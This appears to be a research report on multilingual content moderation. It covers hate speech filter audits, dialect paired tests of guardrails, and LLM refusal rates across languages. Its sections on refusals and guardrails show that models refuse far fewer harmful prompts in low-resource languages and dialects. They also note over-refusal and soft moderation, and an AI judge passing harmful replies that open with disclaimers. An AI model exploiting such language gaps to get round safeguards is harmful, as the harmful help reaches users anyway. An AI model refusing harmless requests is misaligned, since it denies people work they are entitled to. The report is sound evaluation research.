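*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested publicly available hate speech filters, including Google's Perspective API, on random tweets from a single day in September 2022. The sample had 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages, and another 20,000 from each of four countries where most tweets are in English. Three people labelled every tweet. The study scored the filters by *average precision*, which is the share of flagged tweets that are actually hateful, averaged as the threshold for flagging falls and the filter catches more of the hate.

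The best filter for each language averaged 23.1 percent across five European languages and 9.3 percent across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. The best filter for English scored only 10.1 percent, slightly below the best for Arabic, so a filter built on English does not necessarily work well in English.

Some of the gap may reflect differences in how common hate was. About 1.0 percent of the German tweets were hateful, compared with 0.3 percent of the Indonesian ones, and when hate is rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of flagged tweets. But *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit using 540,000 labelled tweets from the same day, also found particularly poor performance in the non-European languages. It added OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to the test, and the model caught most of the hate only by flagging many harmless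 tweets as well.

### Little labelled data

Most filters learn from posts that people have labelled as hateful or harmless, and many languages have few such posts. *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026) describes the first open collection of labelled tweets in code-mixed Wolof, with 3,510 entries. By contrast, Ilevbare, Alabi and colleagues (2024) used an English collection of about 86,000 in *EkoHate*. Their own collection, from the 2023 election for governor of Lagos, had 3,398 tweets in English, Yoruba, Nigerian Pidgin and mixtures of these.

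Labelled examples of hate speech are expensive to collect because hate speech is rare. In *NaijaHate*, a study of Nigerian Twitter, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) labelled about 30,000 random tweets and found 49 hateful ones. At that rate, they would have had to label about 600,000 tweets to find 1,000 hateful ones.

Researchers collect training posts by searching for known slurs or the names of targeted groups. A filter trained on these posts learns the insults its makers already knew, and testing it on similar posts makes it look better than it is. The best filters in *NaijaHate* had an average precision of 83 to 90 percent on selected tweets and about 34 percent on random ones. The random sample had only 49 hateful tweets, so the second figure is imprecise, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

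### Words split in the wrong places

Before a language model reads text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into pieces, which it usually chooses by frequency. One common method starts with single characters, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a large sample of text, joins that pair into one piece, and repeats this thousands of times. If the sample is mostly English, most of the pieces will be common English words and parts of words.

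Tokenizers, which split text into pieces for a model to process, work well for English because its words change little. Quechua builds long words from many small parts. *Rimanqakuma*, "they will definitely speak", consists of *rima-* (to speak), *-nqa* (the future tense) and *-kuma* (emphasis). A tokenizer trained on little Quechua might cut it into *riman*, *qak* and *uma*, and the model would then have to learn from meaningless fragments. An ending can show whether a sentence threatens violence or reports it. A Quechua linguist told Shahid and colleagues that a tokenizer based on the language's grammar had worked significantly better.

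Older filters often add stemming, which reduces related words such as "beautiful" and "beautify" to a common root. A Tamil researcher described how stemming turned *mulaicchu*, a word for nipples that often appears in sexual harassment, into *mulai*, "sprout", which the filter ignored. Large language models don't use stemming, so this error should become rarer, but most still depend on a tokenizer.

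### Mixed languages and improvised spelling

A system that handles each language separately must first identify the language of a code-mixed post, but language identification tools often mistake code-mixed text in Latin letters for English. They also confuse Tamil-English text with Kannada-English or Telugu-English text. A wrong guess can send a post to an unsuitable tokenizer or to a reviewer who cannot read it.

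Some words look like English even when the language has changed. *The Register Gap* (2026) notes that in Nigerian Pidgin, "ginger" can mean motivation and "tank" can mean gratitude. A filter that processes a Pidgin post as English will apply the English meanings of both words.

Informal spelling causes similar problems. In Tamil, *amma* means "mother" and *ama* means "yes". People stretch both words for emphasis, as English speakers do with "yesss", so both can be spelled *aammaa*. A program that standardizes spelling may therefore change "mother" to "yes" in a gendered slur, making the slur look harmless.

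In videos, speech recognition can get a word wrong before the filter receives any text. *AfriSwitch* (2026) tested speech recognition on recordings in which speakers of 16 African languages and varieties switch between languages. One clip opens with the word *gats*. Three systems wrote "gatz", "guys" and "Gas", and a fourth left it out, although all four correctly transcribed a Pidgin phrase a few words later. Training on African speech predicted performance better than model size did, so a larger general-purpose system may not solve the problem.

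### English ideas of harm in the training data

Developers who lack training data in a language often translate English data into it and keep the original labels. If American annotators marked a sentence as toxic, its Swahili translation keeps that label, whether or not Swahili speakers would find it toxic.

A Swahili researcher in the interviews said Google's Perspective API judged two expressions by American standards. Americans casually call a friend "dawg", but this is disrespectful in Kenya, so a filter using American standards would miss the insult. Calling someone fat is an insult in the United States but, the researcher said, can be a compliment in Africa, where the same filter would block it.

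When developers have little modern text in a language, they use whatever exists. Quechua researchers complained that companies rely on old Bible translations and colonial-era texts, which will not contain the insults people use online now. News articles can introduce a different bias. Western media mostly mention the Arabic phrase "Allahu Akbar" ("God is great") in stories about terrorism, so a model can learn to treat an everyday expression of joy or sorrow as a threat.

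*NaijaHate* reports that a filter trained on American posts gave very high hate scores to a Hausa greeting because one word in it is spelled the same as an American slur for Jews. On random Nigerian tweets, the filter's average precision was 0.6 percent. The filter had learned to recognize hate as it appears in the United States. Unfamiliar languages cannot be the main reason for the low score, since 77 percent of the tweets in the wider Nigerian collection were in English.

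### Slurs and targets that the labels leave out

If a policy or labelling scheme lists race and religion but not caste, clan or sect, annotators have no suitable category for some attacks, and the filter gets few examples of them to learn from. In *HateDay*, caste hatred appeared only in the tweets from India, so a developer who tested a filter on American English would have had no reason to notice this gap.

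Even when the policy covers a group, people may refer to that group indirectly. "Herdsmen" sounds like an occupation, but in Nigeria it refers to the Fulani, an ethnic group. One tweet in the Lagos collection told someone to leave Lagos and return to Anambra, a state in Nigeria's mainly Igbo southeast, and used Yoruba to call the person mad. The annotators labelled it hateful, but the filter of Ilevbare and colleagues classified it as merely abusive, missing the ethnic hostility.

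Coded words also change. During Kenya's 2007–08 election crisis, people used *madoadoa*, Swahili for "spots", to spread hatred and violence. By the 2022 election, according to a Tanzanian researcher, they had switched to a phrase from a popular song, which a list of slurs from the earlier election would not have included.

*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) tries to include local targets of hate in a test of hate speech detection for Southeast Asia. Experts from each country studied its laws and proposed which groups to include, such as people living with HIV in the Philippines and Vietnam, and vulnerable workers in Thailand. On one set of test sentences, models without extra training typically had F1 scores of 0.70 to 0.78 for hate about religion and ethnicity, but often below 0.60 for disability and HIV. F1 combines the share of hateful sentences detected with the share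 of flagged sentences that are hateful, and a perfect score is 1. Because the groups are based on national law, the test may leave out minorities that a government itself mistreats.

Filters may also do so poorly in English because datasets underrepresent some targets of hate. Political hatred was among the most common kinds of hate in the English tweets in *HateDay*, but English hate speech datasets contain relatively little of it.

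### Reviewers who cannot read the posts

Platforms usually combine filters with human reviewers, who can correct a filter's mistakes only if they understand the post. Chamisa (2026), in *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20*, retells a Christian Science Monitor report about Bereket Tsegay, who moderated TikTok videos in Kenya. Tsegay spoke Amharic, but his queue included videos in Luo, Kikuyu, Dinka and many other languages. He usually left a video up if nothing looked wrong and nobody had reported it, but he took it down if many people had reported it. An organized group could therefore silence someone by filing enough reports.

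Interviewees described similar problems at other companies. A former employee of one social media company said it had only two Arabic-speaking moderators during the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in late 2010. Another company had Kenyan moderators label Swahili dialects they did not understand. Companies can train their next filter on such labels, so a shortage of reviewers who understand the language can leave the filter with too little good data.

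Replacing employees with volunteers may not help small languages. X's Community Notes lets users write corrections to posts, but a note appears only after people with different political views have rated it helpful. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that a small language may have too few raters, even if their views are diverse.

Reviewers are especially valuable because filters are better at ranking posts than at making final decisions. In the 2026 audit, the 3.2 percent of tweets that the best filters scored highest contained about half of the hateful tweets. In *NaijaHate*, Tonneau and colleagues estimated that reviewers could find 60 percent of the hate on Nigerian Twitter by checking the top 1 percent of tweets, or about 9,200 a day. Finding 76 percent would take ten times as much work.

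### Fixing one failure without the other

A filter trained on the Lagos tweets learned from local data. When it only had to separate hateful tweets from normal ones, it did as well on mixed-language tweets (an F1 score of 92.6 out of 100) as on English ones (91.7). Mixing languages evidently caused little trouble once the training data included it. But when the filter also had to tell hateful tweets from abusive ones, it scored only 55.4 on the hateful class, compared with 85.9 on the abusive class. The categories themselves are part of the difficulty, since the two annotators agreed only moderately before discussing their differences.

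A filter trained on tweets about the 2020 US election scored 60.7 on hateful tweets from that election and 34.1 on hateful tweets from Lagos. The reverse test gave a similar result, with a filter trained on the Lagos tweets scoring 38.3 on the hateful American ones. Most of the Lagos tweets were in English, so differences in local context probably explain much of the drop in both directions.

Ng and colleagues found that extra training can improve a model's grasp of a language yet make it worse at detecting some kinds of hate. They tested 12 models on sentences in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Eight scored lowest in Tagalog, and the other four, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini, scored lowest in Thai. The models detected threats and slurs well but did badly on implied hate and on *counter-speech*, in which someone quotes a hateful statement to condemn it.

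The researchers then further trained nine open models on labelled social media posts, including 5,000 in Tagalog. The Tagalog score of SeaLion, a model built for the region, rose from 58.4 to 74.0. But several models became worse at recognizing implied insults in Indonesian. Ng and colleagues suspect that the posts contained a lot of open abuse and few subtle examples, which taught the models to rely on offensive words. Counter-speech scores improved in several languages but often stayed below chance.

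The evidence is not entirely consistent, because the same training improved detection of implied hate in a second set of sentences written by a language model. The main set also began as 655 English sentence templates. Native speakers translated and checked them, but hate with no English equivalent would be hard to capture this way.

The Hindi word list failed in the opposite way, and adding more local slurs in Devanagari would not have changed the result.

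Sabadin and colleagues argue that moderation targets wording rather than the behaviour that causes harm. Their example is the message "don't tell your mum about our chats", which is alarming when an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old but harmless when an older sibling sends it about a surprise present. A filter that checks only the message cannot distinguish the two cases. They propose that filters look for actions such as demanding secrecy, isolating someone or extracting money, which occur in every language.

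One test of how far current systems depend on particular words used published test sentences in 11 languages. Some expressed hate without slurs or swear words, and others were harmless but resembled hate, such as counter-speech. A system's score was the chance that it would rank a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. Five open systems were tested in all 11 languages, and 51 of the 55 results were reliably below the accuracy of native speakers.

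The best system in English scored 0.87, compared with 0.99 for native speakers. Unfamiliar vocabulary is unlikely to explain that gap, so much of it presumably comes from misreading context. The same system scored 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi written in Latin letters, where native speakers scored 0.86 and 0.92. These much larger gaps suggest that the system also has trouble with the languages themselves. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the system's developers designed it to judge requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

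These results support the claim about words but do not test the proposed remedy. Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge that no public collection yet contains matched pairs like the one about the child's mother. They run or advise a company that sells software for detecting harmful behaviour. Their approach would still need data in other languages, because a filter has to understand Swahili to recognize a demand for secrecy in Swahili. It would also require platforms to analyse more of people's private conversations.

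### The language gap in safety research

Researchers have given other languages much less attention than English. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*. They searched the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society for language technology, for abstracts containing "safe" or "safety". After reading the papers, they discarded the 28 percent that were off topic.

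Papers that studied only English outnumbered the rest by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Research on other languages also grew, but much more slowly. Chinese, the second most studied language, had about a tenth as much research as English.

Most other languages appeared only in large comparisons. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages. A paper that broad can report a score for Afrikaans but has little room to explain Afrikaans insults. Yong and colleagues give the example of the insult "banana", which some people in Southeast Asia use for a person of Asian descent who they think has adopted Western values. A researcher who only translated English test questions would be unlikely to think of it.

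About half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied, while all the remaining papers did. Readers can therefore easily assume that a safeguard works in general when its developers tested it only in English.

The review's search terms probably missed some relevant work, because a paper on hate speech in Hausa might never use the word "safety". The true imbalance in hate speech research could therefore be smaller than the review suggests. The review also covers work only up to 2024, so it misses much of the recent work on Southeast Asian and African languages.

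### Scarce data or company priorities

Researchers broadly agree that many languages have too little data, but they disagree about whether the shortage is the root of the problem or a result of colonial history and how companies spend their money.

Olofsson (2025), in *When AI Can't Understand Your Language, Democracy Breaks Down*, presents evidence that data matters. Low scores on SAHARA, a benchmark covering 517 African languages, are attributed to missing data rather than to the complexity of the languages. If scarcity is the root cause, collecting more text and labels should close most of the gap, and languages with plenty of data should already have good protection. However, Olofsson blames the scarcity on decades of underinvestment, so money is the underlying cause in this explanation too.

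Shahid and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to colonial history and company priorities. Colonial governments suppressed many local languages, which left less written material to digitize. Companies now hold large amounts of new text in these languages but restrict access to it. Researchers interviewed for the study criticized TikTok, for example, for offering its data only to researchers in the United States and Europe. One Quechua speaker said that when their group approached Google about building a collection of texts, the company proposed that they work as volunteers. On this view, even with more data, companies would still neglect languages that bring in little revenue unless regulators forced them to do otherwise.

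*HateDay* found no significant correlation between the amount of labelled data and how well filters worked across its 12 languages and countries. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the data argument, that filters work worse outside English because they have less labelled data. Performance did correlate, at 0.76, with how closely the targets of hate in the datasets matched those in real tweets. India had a good match and the highest average precision, at 42.9 percent. But twelve cases are few, and India's score also benefited from having the highest share of hateful tweets. The study included no language with as little data as Quechua or Wolof, for which the amount may matter much more.

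Staffing is stronger evidence of platforms' priorities. In a simulation based on the moderator numbers that X reported in November 2023, Tonneau and colleagues found that human review could meaningfully reduce exposure to hate in English, French and German, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained "effectively unmoderated". Revenue and regulation seem more likely reasons for this than scarce data or colonial suppression of the language. Scarcity cannot explain the result for Spanish, which is not short of data and in which filters did comparatively well. Colonial suppression cannot explain it for Spanish or Portuguese, since both were the languages of colonial powers.

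Some failures have little to do with language. Five months after the 2022 tweets appeared, 80 percent of the hateful ones were still online, regardless of language. Germany had a law requiring platforms to remove illegal content, but removal rates were no higher in German, possibly because the authorities had fined companies for poor reporting and procedures rather than for leaving hate online. Before Kenya's 2022 election, Facebook approved advertisements with explicit hate speech in both English and Swahili, according to an investigation that Olofsson describes.

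Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how companies allocate resources, not because of technical limits. This is convincing for English, where they estimate that preventing 80 percent of users' exposure to hateful tweets would have cost about 1.3 percent of Twitter's annual revenue. The figure for all eight languages together was 7.9 percent. Arabic needed at least ten times as many moderators as German for a similar reduction, partly because of the number of tweets and partly because filters were worse at finding the hate. Weak filters therefore make a language more expensive to moderate, which gives a company trying to save money another reason to neglect it.

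## Tests of guardrails across languages and dialects

If a filter catches less of the hate in Hausa posts than in English ones, it may be worse at Hausa, or the Hausa posts may be subtler. A *paired test* rules out the second explanation by giving the system the same request in two languages or dialects, so that only the wording differs. The pork prompt, which a filter passed with "masjid" but flagged with "mosque", was a paired test with a single pair.

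### Pairs and translation errors

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 harmful prompts in English and a Swahili translation of each. The filter flags both versions of 500 prompts, neither version of 200, only the English version of 220 and only the Swahili version of 80. Its detection rate is 72 percent in English and 58 percent in Swahili. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor sets aside the 700 pairs that the filter treated alike. If language made no difference, the other 300 would split roughly evenly, and a split of 220 to 80 would almost never occur by chance. The auditor also needs pairs of harmless prompts, because a filter that flagged everything in Swahili would detect 100 percent of the harmful ones.

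These tests depend on faithful translation. If the translator softens a threat, the filter may be right to pass the Swahili version, but the test counts this as a miss. In *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (2026), Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues reviewed 43 studies and found that researchers commonly machine-translated English prompts. This often shifted the meaning, introduced grammatical errors and kept content irrelevant to the local culture.

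Even an accurate translation can change whether a request is harmful. In a government test of language models, one prompt about copyright involved T. S. Eliot's poem "The Waste Land". Reviewers judged the replies to the Cantonese version by Canadian law, under which the poem's copyright had expired in 2016, so copyright was no longer a reason to refuse the request.

### Five English dialects

The most detailed paired test of image guardrails, *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026), covers only English. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to rewrite 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts from standard American English into African American Vernacular English, Chicano English (a variety influenced by Spanish), colloquial Singaporean English, Indian English and Jamaican English, producing 23,080 dialect prompts. They dropped any harmful prompt that GPT-5.4 refused to rewrite in even one dialect,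 which removed some of the most violent and sexual ones.

The harmful prompts cover 14 categories, including gore, drugs, weapons, pornography and company logos, but not hate speech. The study therefore shows how filters react to dialect, but applying its findings to hateful prompts in dialect is an inference.

Kim and colleagues tested three text filters. NSFW-T is a small open classifier, LatentGuard compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts, and the third is OpenAI's Moderation API, used here only on text. The table gives false alarms per 1,000 harmless prompts and catches per 1,000 harmful ones:

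| Variety of English | NSFW-T, false alarms | NSFW-T, caught | LatentGuard, false alarms | LatentGuard, caught | OpenAI, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 156 | 716 | 38 | 373 | 300 |
| African American | 324 | 881 | 81 | 524 | 269 |
| Chicano | 438 | 761 | 28 | 452 | 282 |
| Singaporean | 213 | 741 | 86 | 419 | 285 |
| Indian | 157 | 694 | 13 | 346 | 298 |
| Jamaican | 80 | 732 | 65 | 417 | 254 |

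NSFW-T blocked nearly three times as many harmless prompts in Chicano English as in standard English. One of them described a passenger train at a station at dusk. The standard English version scored 0.15 for toxicity, below the threshold of 0.5, but the Chicano English version, in which the lights were "all glowing and stuff", scored 0.93.

NSFW-T raised 168 more false alarms with African American English than with standard English, and it also caught 165 more harmful prompts. Lowering the threshold for this dialect alone would have roughly the same effect. With Jamaican English, NSFW-T raised about half as many false alarms as with standard English and caught slightly more harmful prompts.

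LatentGuard worked a little better for speakers of Chicano English than for speakers of standard English, catching more harmful prompts without raising more false alarms. The researchers describe it as over-flagging harmful prompts in dialect, which is an odd description because the tool is meant to flag harmful prompts.

OpenAI's tool had the opposite problem. It caught fewer harmful prompts in Jamaican English (254) than in standard English (300), while its false alarms stayed at 3 or fewer per 1,000 in every variety. Even 300 is low, perhaps because nearly a fifth of the harmful prompts are requests for logos or cartoon characters, which a tool for detecting violence, sex and hate is unlikely to flag.

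### Did the filters react to dialect?

Kim and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translate the dialect prompts back into standard English. OpenAI's tool gave the original and the back-translated version the same verdict in 98.9 percent of cases, and another model judged that 98.5 percent of the pairs had the same content. These results suggest that the dialect prompts kept the original meaning, but they are weaker evidence about the style, because a model translating into standard English will remove any slang that GPT-5.4 put in.

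Writing style may have affected the largest number in the table, the 438 false alarms, more than the others. The harmless originals are mostly lists of keywords, with camera terms such as "35mm lens", whereas the Chicano versions are conversational. A text encoder scored the similarity between a harmless prompt and its Chicano version at 0.61, where 1 means identical. Two different prompts about the same kind of subject scored 0.56. The pictures from the two versions were much more alike than the texts, so the rewriting probably preserved the content. But some of the false alarms may be a reaction to the conversational style rather than the dialect. A casual version in standard English would have tested this.

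The researchers also tested whether the filters misjudge any unfamiliar text, not just dialect. They randomly swapped, deleted and replaced letters in the standard English prompts until the text encoder's output had shifted as far from the original as it had for the dialect versions. If unfamiliarity were the whole problem, these typos would have caused as many errors as dialect, but they had almost no effect on NSFW-T. A harmless prompt about a boy on a skateboard scored 0.05 in standard English, 0.04 with typos and 0.92 in African American English. Across all the harmless prompts, typos changed the false alarm rate by about 1 per 1,000, while Chicano English raised it by 282 per 1,000.

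The control gives less support to the claim about OpenAI's tool. Typos that changed the text as much as Jamaican English does were enough to reduce the tool's catches by 28 per 1,000, compared with a total drop of 46 for Jamaican English itself. More than half of that drop could therefore come from the text looking unusual rather than from the dialect.

The gap between dialect and typos was close to zero for Indian English with NSFW-T and OpenAI's tool. Kim and colleagues conclude that filters penalize features of marginalized dialects rather than unfamiliar grammar itself. A simpler explanation for the small gap is that GPT-5.4 changed the prompts very little, so the filters had almost no difference to react to. The harmful prompts in Indian English had a similarity of 0.97 to the originals, compared with 0.70 for Jamaican English.

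The researchers also tested OpenAI's tool on German and Arabic. Per 1,000 harmful prompts, it caught 319 in standard German and 241 in Bavarian, and 277 in Modern Standard Arabic and 252 in Egyptian Arabic. The tool did no worse on standard German than on standard English, but the drop from standard German to Bavarian was larger than the drop for any English dialect. However, these prompts were machine-translated twice, and the typo control covered only English.

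### Guardrails inside the image generator

Kim and colleagues then tested two guardrails that act during generation, both on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model from 2022. PromptGuard adds a trained set of numbers to the encoded prompt to push the picture away from unsafe content. Safe Latent Diffusion steers the picture away from such content at each denoising step. The researchers generated the images for each pair of prompts from the same random noise.

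The researchers counted how often a guardrail made the picture for a harmless prompt match the request much less closely. PromptGuard did this for 20 percent of the prompts in standard English, 40 percent in Indian English and 50 percent in Chicano English. Indian English speakers had fared about as well as anyone with the text filters, but here the rate for their dialect was twice that for standard English. The measure is rough, because a change in style or layout can also make the match worse.

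Safe Latent Diffusion spoiled under 1 percent of the pictures in every variety, and the researchers call it robust. But it is also weak, and a guardrail that rarely changes anything will treat all dialects alike. Of the pictures that were harmful without a guardrail, 54 to 88 percent were still harmful with Safe Latent Diffusion, depending on the dialect and the classifier used for scoring, compared with 1 to 15 percent with PromptGuard.

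Without a guardrail, the dialect of the prompt hardly affected how harmful the pictures were. No dialect changed either of the two average harm scores by more than 1.9 points, on scales of at least 100 points. The problem therefore seems to arise where the system processes text. But this finding covers only harmful content. Pictures from harmful prompts in Jamaican English resembled their standard counterparts less than those from other dialects did, so the model probably follows such prompts less faithfully. No one measured whether prompts in Jamaican English changed the skin colour of the people in the pictures.

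### Retraining a filter

To find the cause, Kim and colleagues retrained the type of classifier that NSFW-T uses on mixtures of standard and dialect prompts, keeping the total number fixed. They tested it on prompts whose originals it had never seen, and averaged the results over ten runs:

| Standard English in the training set | Accuracy for the worst-served group | Average gap in false alarm rate |
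|---|---|---|
| 100% | 68.2% | 11.5 points |
| 99.5% | 84.6% | 5.2 points |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.1 points |
| Equal shares of all six varieties | 99.95% | 0.0 points |

A "group" is one variety of English combined with one label, such as harmless prompts in Chicano English. Average accuracy was still 95 percent when the training set contained no dialect, so the average hid the failure.

The classifier needed surprisingly little dialect data. The training set held about 4,150 prompts, so 1 percent is roughly 40 prompts, or eight for each dialect. Kim and colleagues' figures indicate that the classifier doesn't need balanced safety data, which they write is practically infeasible to collect for marginalized dialects. When dialect made up 0.5 percent of the training set, the gap fell from 5.2 to 3.0 points if the classifier was shown its dialect examples more often, but the runs varied so much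 that this could be chance.

Scores this close to 100 percent also suggest that the task was too easy. The harmless prompts were keyword lists made from photo captions, while the harmful ones came from a separate collection that contains many ordinary sentences. A classifier could score very well by learning to tell lists from sentences, but it would then fail on harmless prompts that GPT-5.4 had turned into casual speech. GPT-5.4 also wrote the dialect in both the training and the test prompts, and no native speaker checked them. The retrained filter may therefore have learned a version of Chicano English that real speakers might not recognize.

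In *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern from a broader test of 20 safety classifiers on 50 English dialects. Average accuracy was 82.8 percent for standard American English and 67.1 percent for the dialects, and it was lowest for White Zimbabwean English. Showing the classifiers eight examples shrank the gap from 15.7 points to 1.8, but only because accuracy on standard English fell to 67.7 percent; accuracy on the dialects did not improve. Training on dialect examples raised accuracy to about 97 percent and nearly closed the overall gap, although the classifiers still missed more harmful content in six of the dialects.

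### Refusals by language models

Tests comparing whole languages mostly measure how often chat models refuse prompts. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) translated 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts into 23 languages and gave them to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models refused 87.9 percent of the harmful prompts in ten languages with plenty of text online, such as English and Japanese. They refused 78.9 percent in a middle group that included Hindi and Arabic, and 43.9 percent in Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Between the first and last groups, the refusal rate fell from 94.5 to 70.3 percent for Google's Gemma 2 and from 85.6 to 28.8 percent for Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

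Refusal rates also vary widely among low-resource languages. Ivanova found in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) that a larger Qwen2.5 model failed to refuse 4.9 percent of harmful requests in English, 24.7 percent in Belarusian, 61.5 percent in Yoruba and 92.0 percent in Tajik. Belarusian has more digital text than Tajik, and its closeness to Russian probably helps too. The number of speakers does not explain the order, since Tajik has more native speakers than Belarusian.

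These figures count every reply that is not a refusal, including nonsense. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) notes that a lower refusal rate does not by itself prove that a model gave unsafe help, and a model with very limited Tajik may be unable to produce much dangerous content in it. In the same study, a more recent commercial model, GPT-5.4-mini, refused 97.4 to 99.5 percent of harmful prompts however the researchers mixed English with Chinese or Spanish. Those are well-resourced languages, so the result does not show how the model would respond in Tajik or Yoruba.

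National AI safety institutes, government bodies that test AI models, have done some of the most careful translation. They announced a joint exercise in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025), and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The institutes produced more than 6,000 translated prompts in nine languages, had native speakers check them, and tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. People then judged whether each reply was safe and relevant.

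The gap between English and the other languages was much smaller than in the other tests. This may be largely because the two models were larger than those Aziz and colleagues used and most of the languages had more data available. On average, 85.1 percent of one model's replies and 73.7 percent of the other's were acceptable, and every language came within about 10 to 15 percent of English. On privacy, English scored lower than the best of the other languages, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. Safeguards were weakest against deliberate attempts to get round them, especially outside English. In Swahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 points.

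The exercise also tested a language model as a judge. The model and the human reviewers disagreed on 18.9 percent of replies in Japanese and 15.0 percent in Telugu. Often, the model had accepted a reply that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. These disagreements cast doubt on studies that relied on automated scoring alone, which include well over half of those in the review by Krasnodębska and colleagues.

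Hate speech was not among the exercise's five harm categories. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a later joint exercise, from July 2025, that translated tests of AI agents from English into eight languages. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026) found no published joint exercise after that one.

### More moderation in Zulu

The largest comparison found over-refusal. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, a paper for the 2026 NDSS security conference, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues sent sensitive statements and questions in 13 languages to 15 models, connecting to the commercial ones from 12 countries, and collected over 700,000 replies. They separated "hard" moderation (outright refusal) from "soft" moderation, such as evasive answers, long disclaimers or ethical objections.

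Zulu had the highest rate of both kinds of moderation combined, at 33.8 percent of replies, and Portuguese had the lowest, at 22.4 percent. German had the most outright refusals, at 13.3 percent. Moderation also varied with the location of the request. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated more than half of its replies to a set of statements about German politics for requests from India, about 35 percent for those from Germany and 29 percent for those from Brazil.

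Soft moderation is a very broad category, though. When a user wrote that gay people were a burden to society, Gemini disagreed and said that everyone deserves respect. The researchers count that reply as soft moderation, but most people would call it a good answer. For hate speech, 52.5 percent of replies were soft moderation and only 8.5 percent were refusals. Irrelevant answers also count as soft moderation, and a model that understands Zulu poorly will give more of them. Lipphardt and colleagues suspect that models with little Zulu in their training data respond cautiously. They may be right, but the total for Zulu also includes incomprehension and sensible disagreement.

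### Signals of harm inside the models

A model that answers a harmful request in Hausa may have failed to detect the harm or detected it and answered anyway. The reply can look the same in both cases, so researchers have examined the models' internal computations.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, did this for Twi (a language of Ghana), Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful prompts and also wrote localized versions with local expressions and settings. While a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for safe ones. The result, *r*, is a direction that represents harm in English. They calculated the same difference, *d*, in each African language, and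 then measured how much of the English signal it retained:

retained share = (*r* · *d*) / (*r* · *r*) × 100 percent.

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results. If *r* is (10, 0) and *d* is (1, 8), the retained share is 10/100, or 10 percent. In this example, the model clearly treats harmful and safe prompts in the second language differently, but mostly along a direction unrelated to harm in English.

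The retained share was below 10 percent in nearly every combination of model and language. Swahili in Llama was the exception, at about 27 percent. For Hausa, the share was never above 1 percent. Some values were negative, meaning that harmful prompts lay slightly towards the safe side. Literal and localized prompts gave similar results in most cases, which suggests that the language itself caused more of the loss than the cultural references did.

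Oppong and colleagues measured numbers inside models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, not refusals, so their results do not show how often any model would answer a harmful question in Hausa. Aziz and colleagues compared such numbers with refusals and drew a different conclusion. They took a harm direction from ten well-resourced languages and used it to score prompts in the other languages. In most languages, a random harmful prompt scored above a random harmless one more than 85 percent of the time, even where the model seldom refused. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower overall, so fewer reached the level at which the model refuses.

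Both studies tested Swahili and Amharic. Their Amharic findings cannot both be right in general, because a signal that points slightly the wrong way cannot also rank prompts correctly, but the studies used different prompts and layers. Aziz and colleagues chose the layer in each model that most affected its refusals, so their measurement is the better guide to behaviour. If they are right, some of these models already detect much of the harm and mainly need a lower threshold in those languages.

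### The dual curse

Lucas and colleagues argue that speakers of low-resource languages suffer a "dual curse", in which models give them more harmful content than English speakers get and help them less, partly by refusing harmless requests. In this report's terms, the same group would face both under-detection and over-blocking.

One proposed cause is the way developers train models to be safe. Before safety training, an early Llama 2 model produced harmful replies 77.4 percent of the time in well-resourced languages and 80.4 percent in low-resource ones. Afterwards, the rates were 35.6 and 57.0 percent. This training uses a *reward model*, which scores the chat model's replies so that it learns to produce better ones. In low-resource languages, reward models picked the better of two replies only 49 to 50 percent of the time, no better than chance. Lucas and colleagues conclude that developers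 must build in safety earlier, during the main training.

The figures support the claim that safety training creates the gap, but not that it is ineffective in low-resource languages, where it still cut the rate of harmful responses by 23 points.

The evidence for the curse is limited. The main figures come from a 2024 study of GPT-4, in which harmful replies rose from 1 percent in English to 35 percent in low-resource languages and instruction-following fell by 20 points. Lucas and colleagues say these figures need replication. The drop in instruction-following also doesn't measure refusals, because a model can misread a question in Javanese without any guardrail blocking its answer.

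There is reason to doubt that missed harm and false alarms would usually rise together. If a language only lowers all of a filter's scores, the filter misses more harm but raises fewer false alarms, and raising all the scores does the reverse. Both errors grow only when the filter becomes worse at telling harmful content from harmless content.

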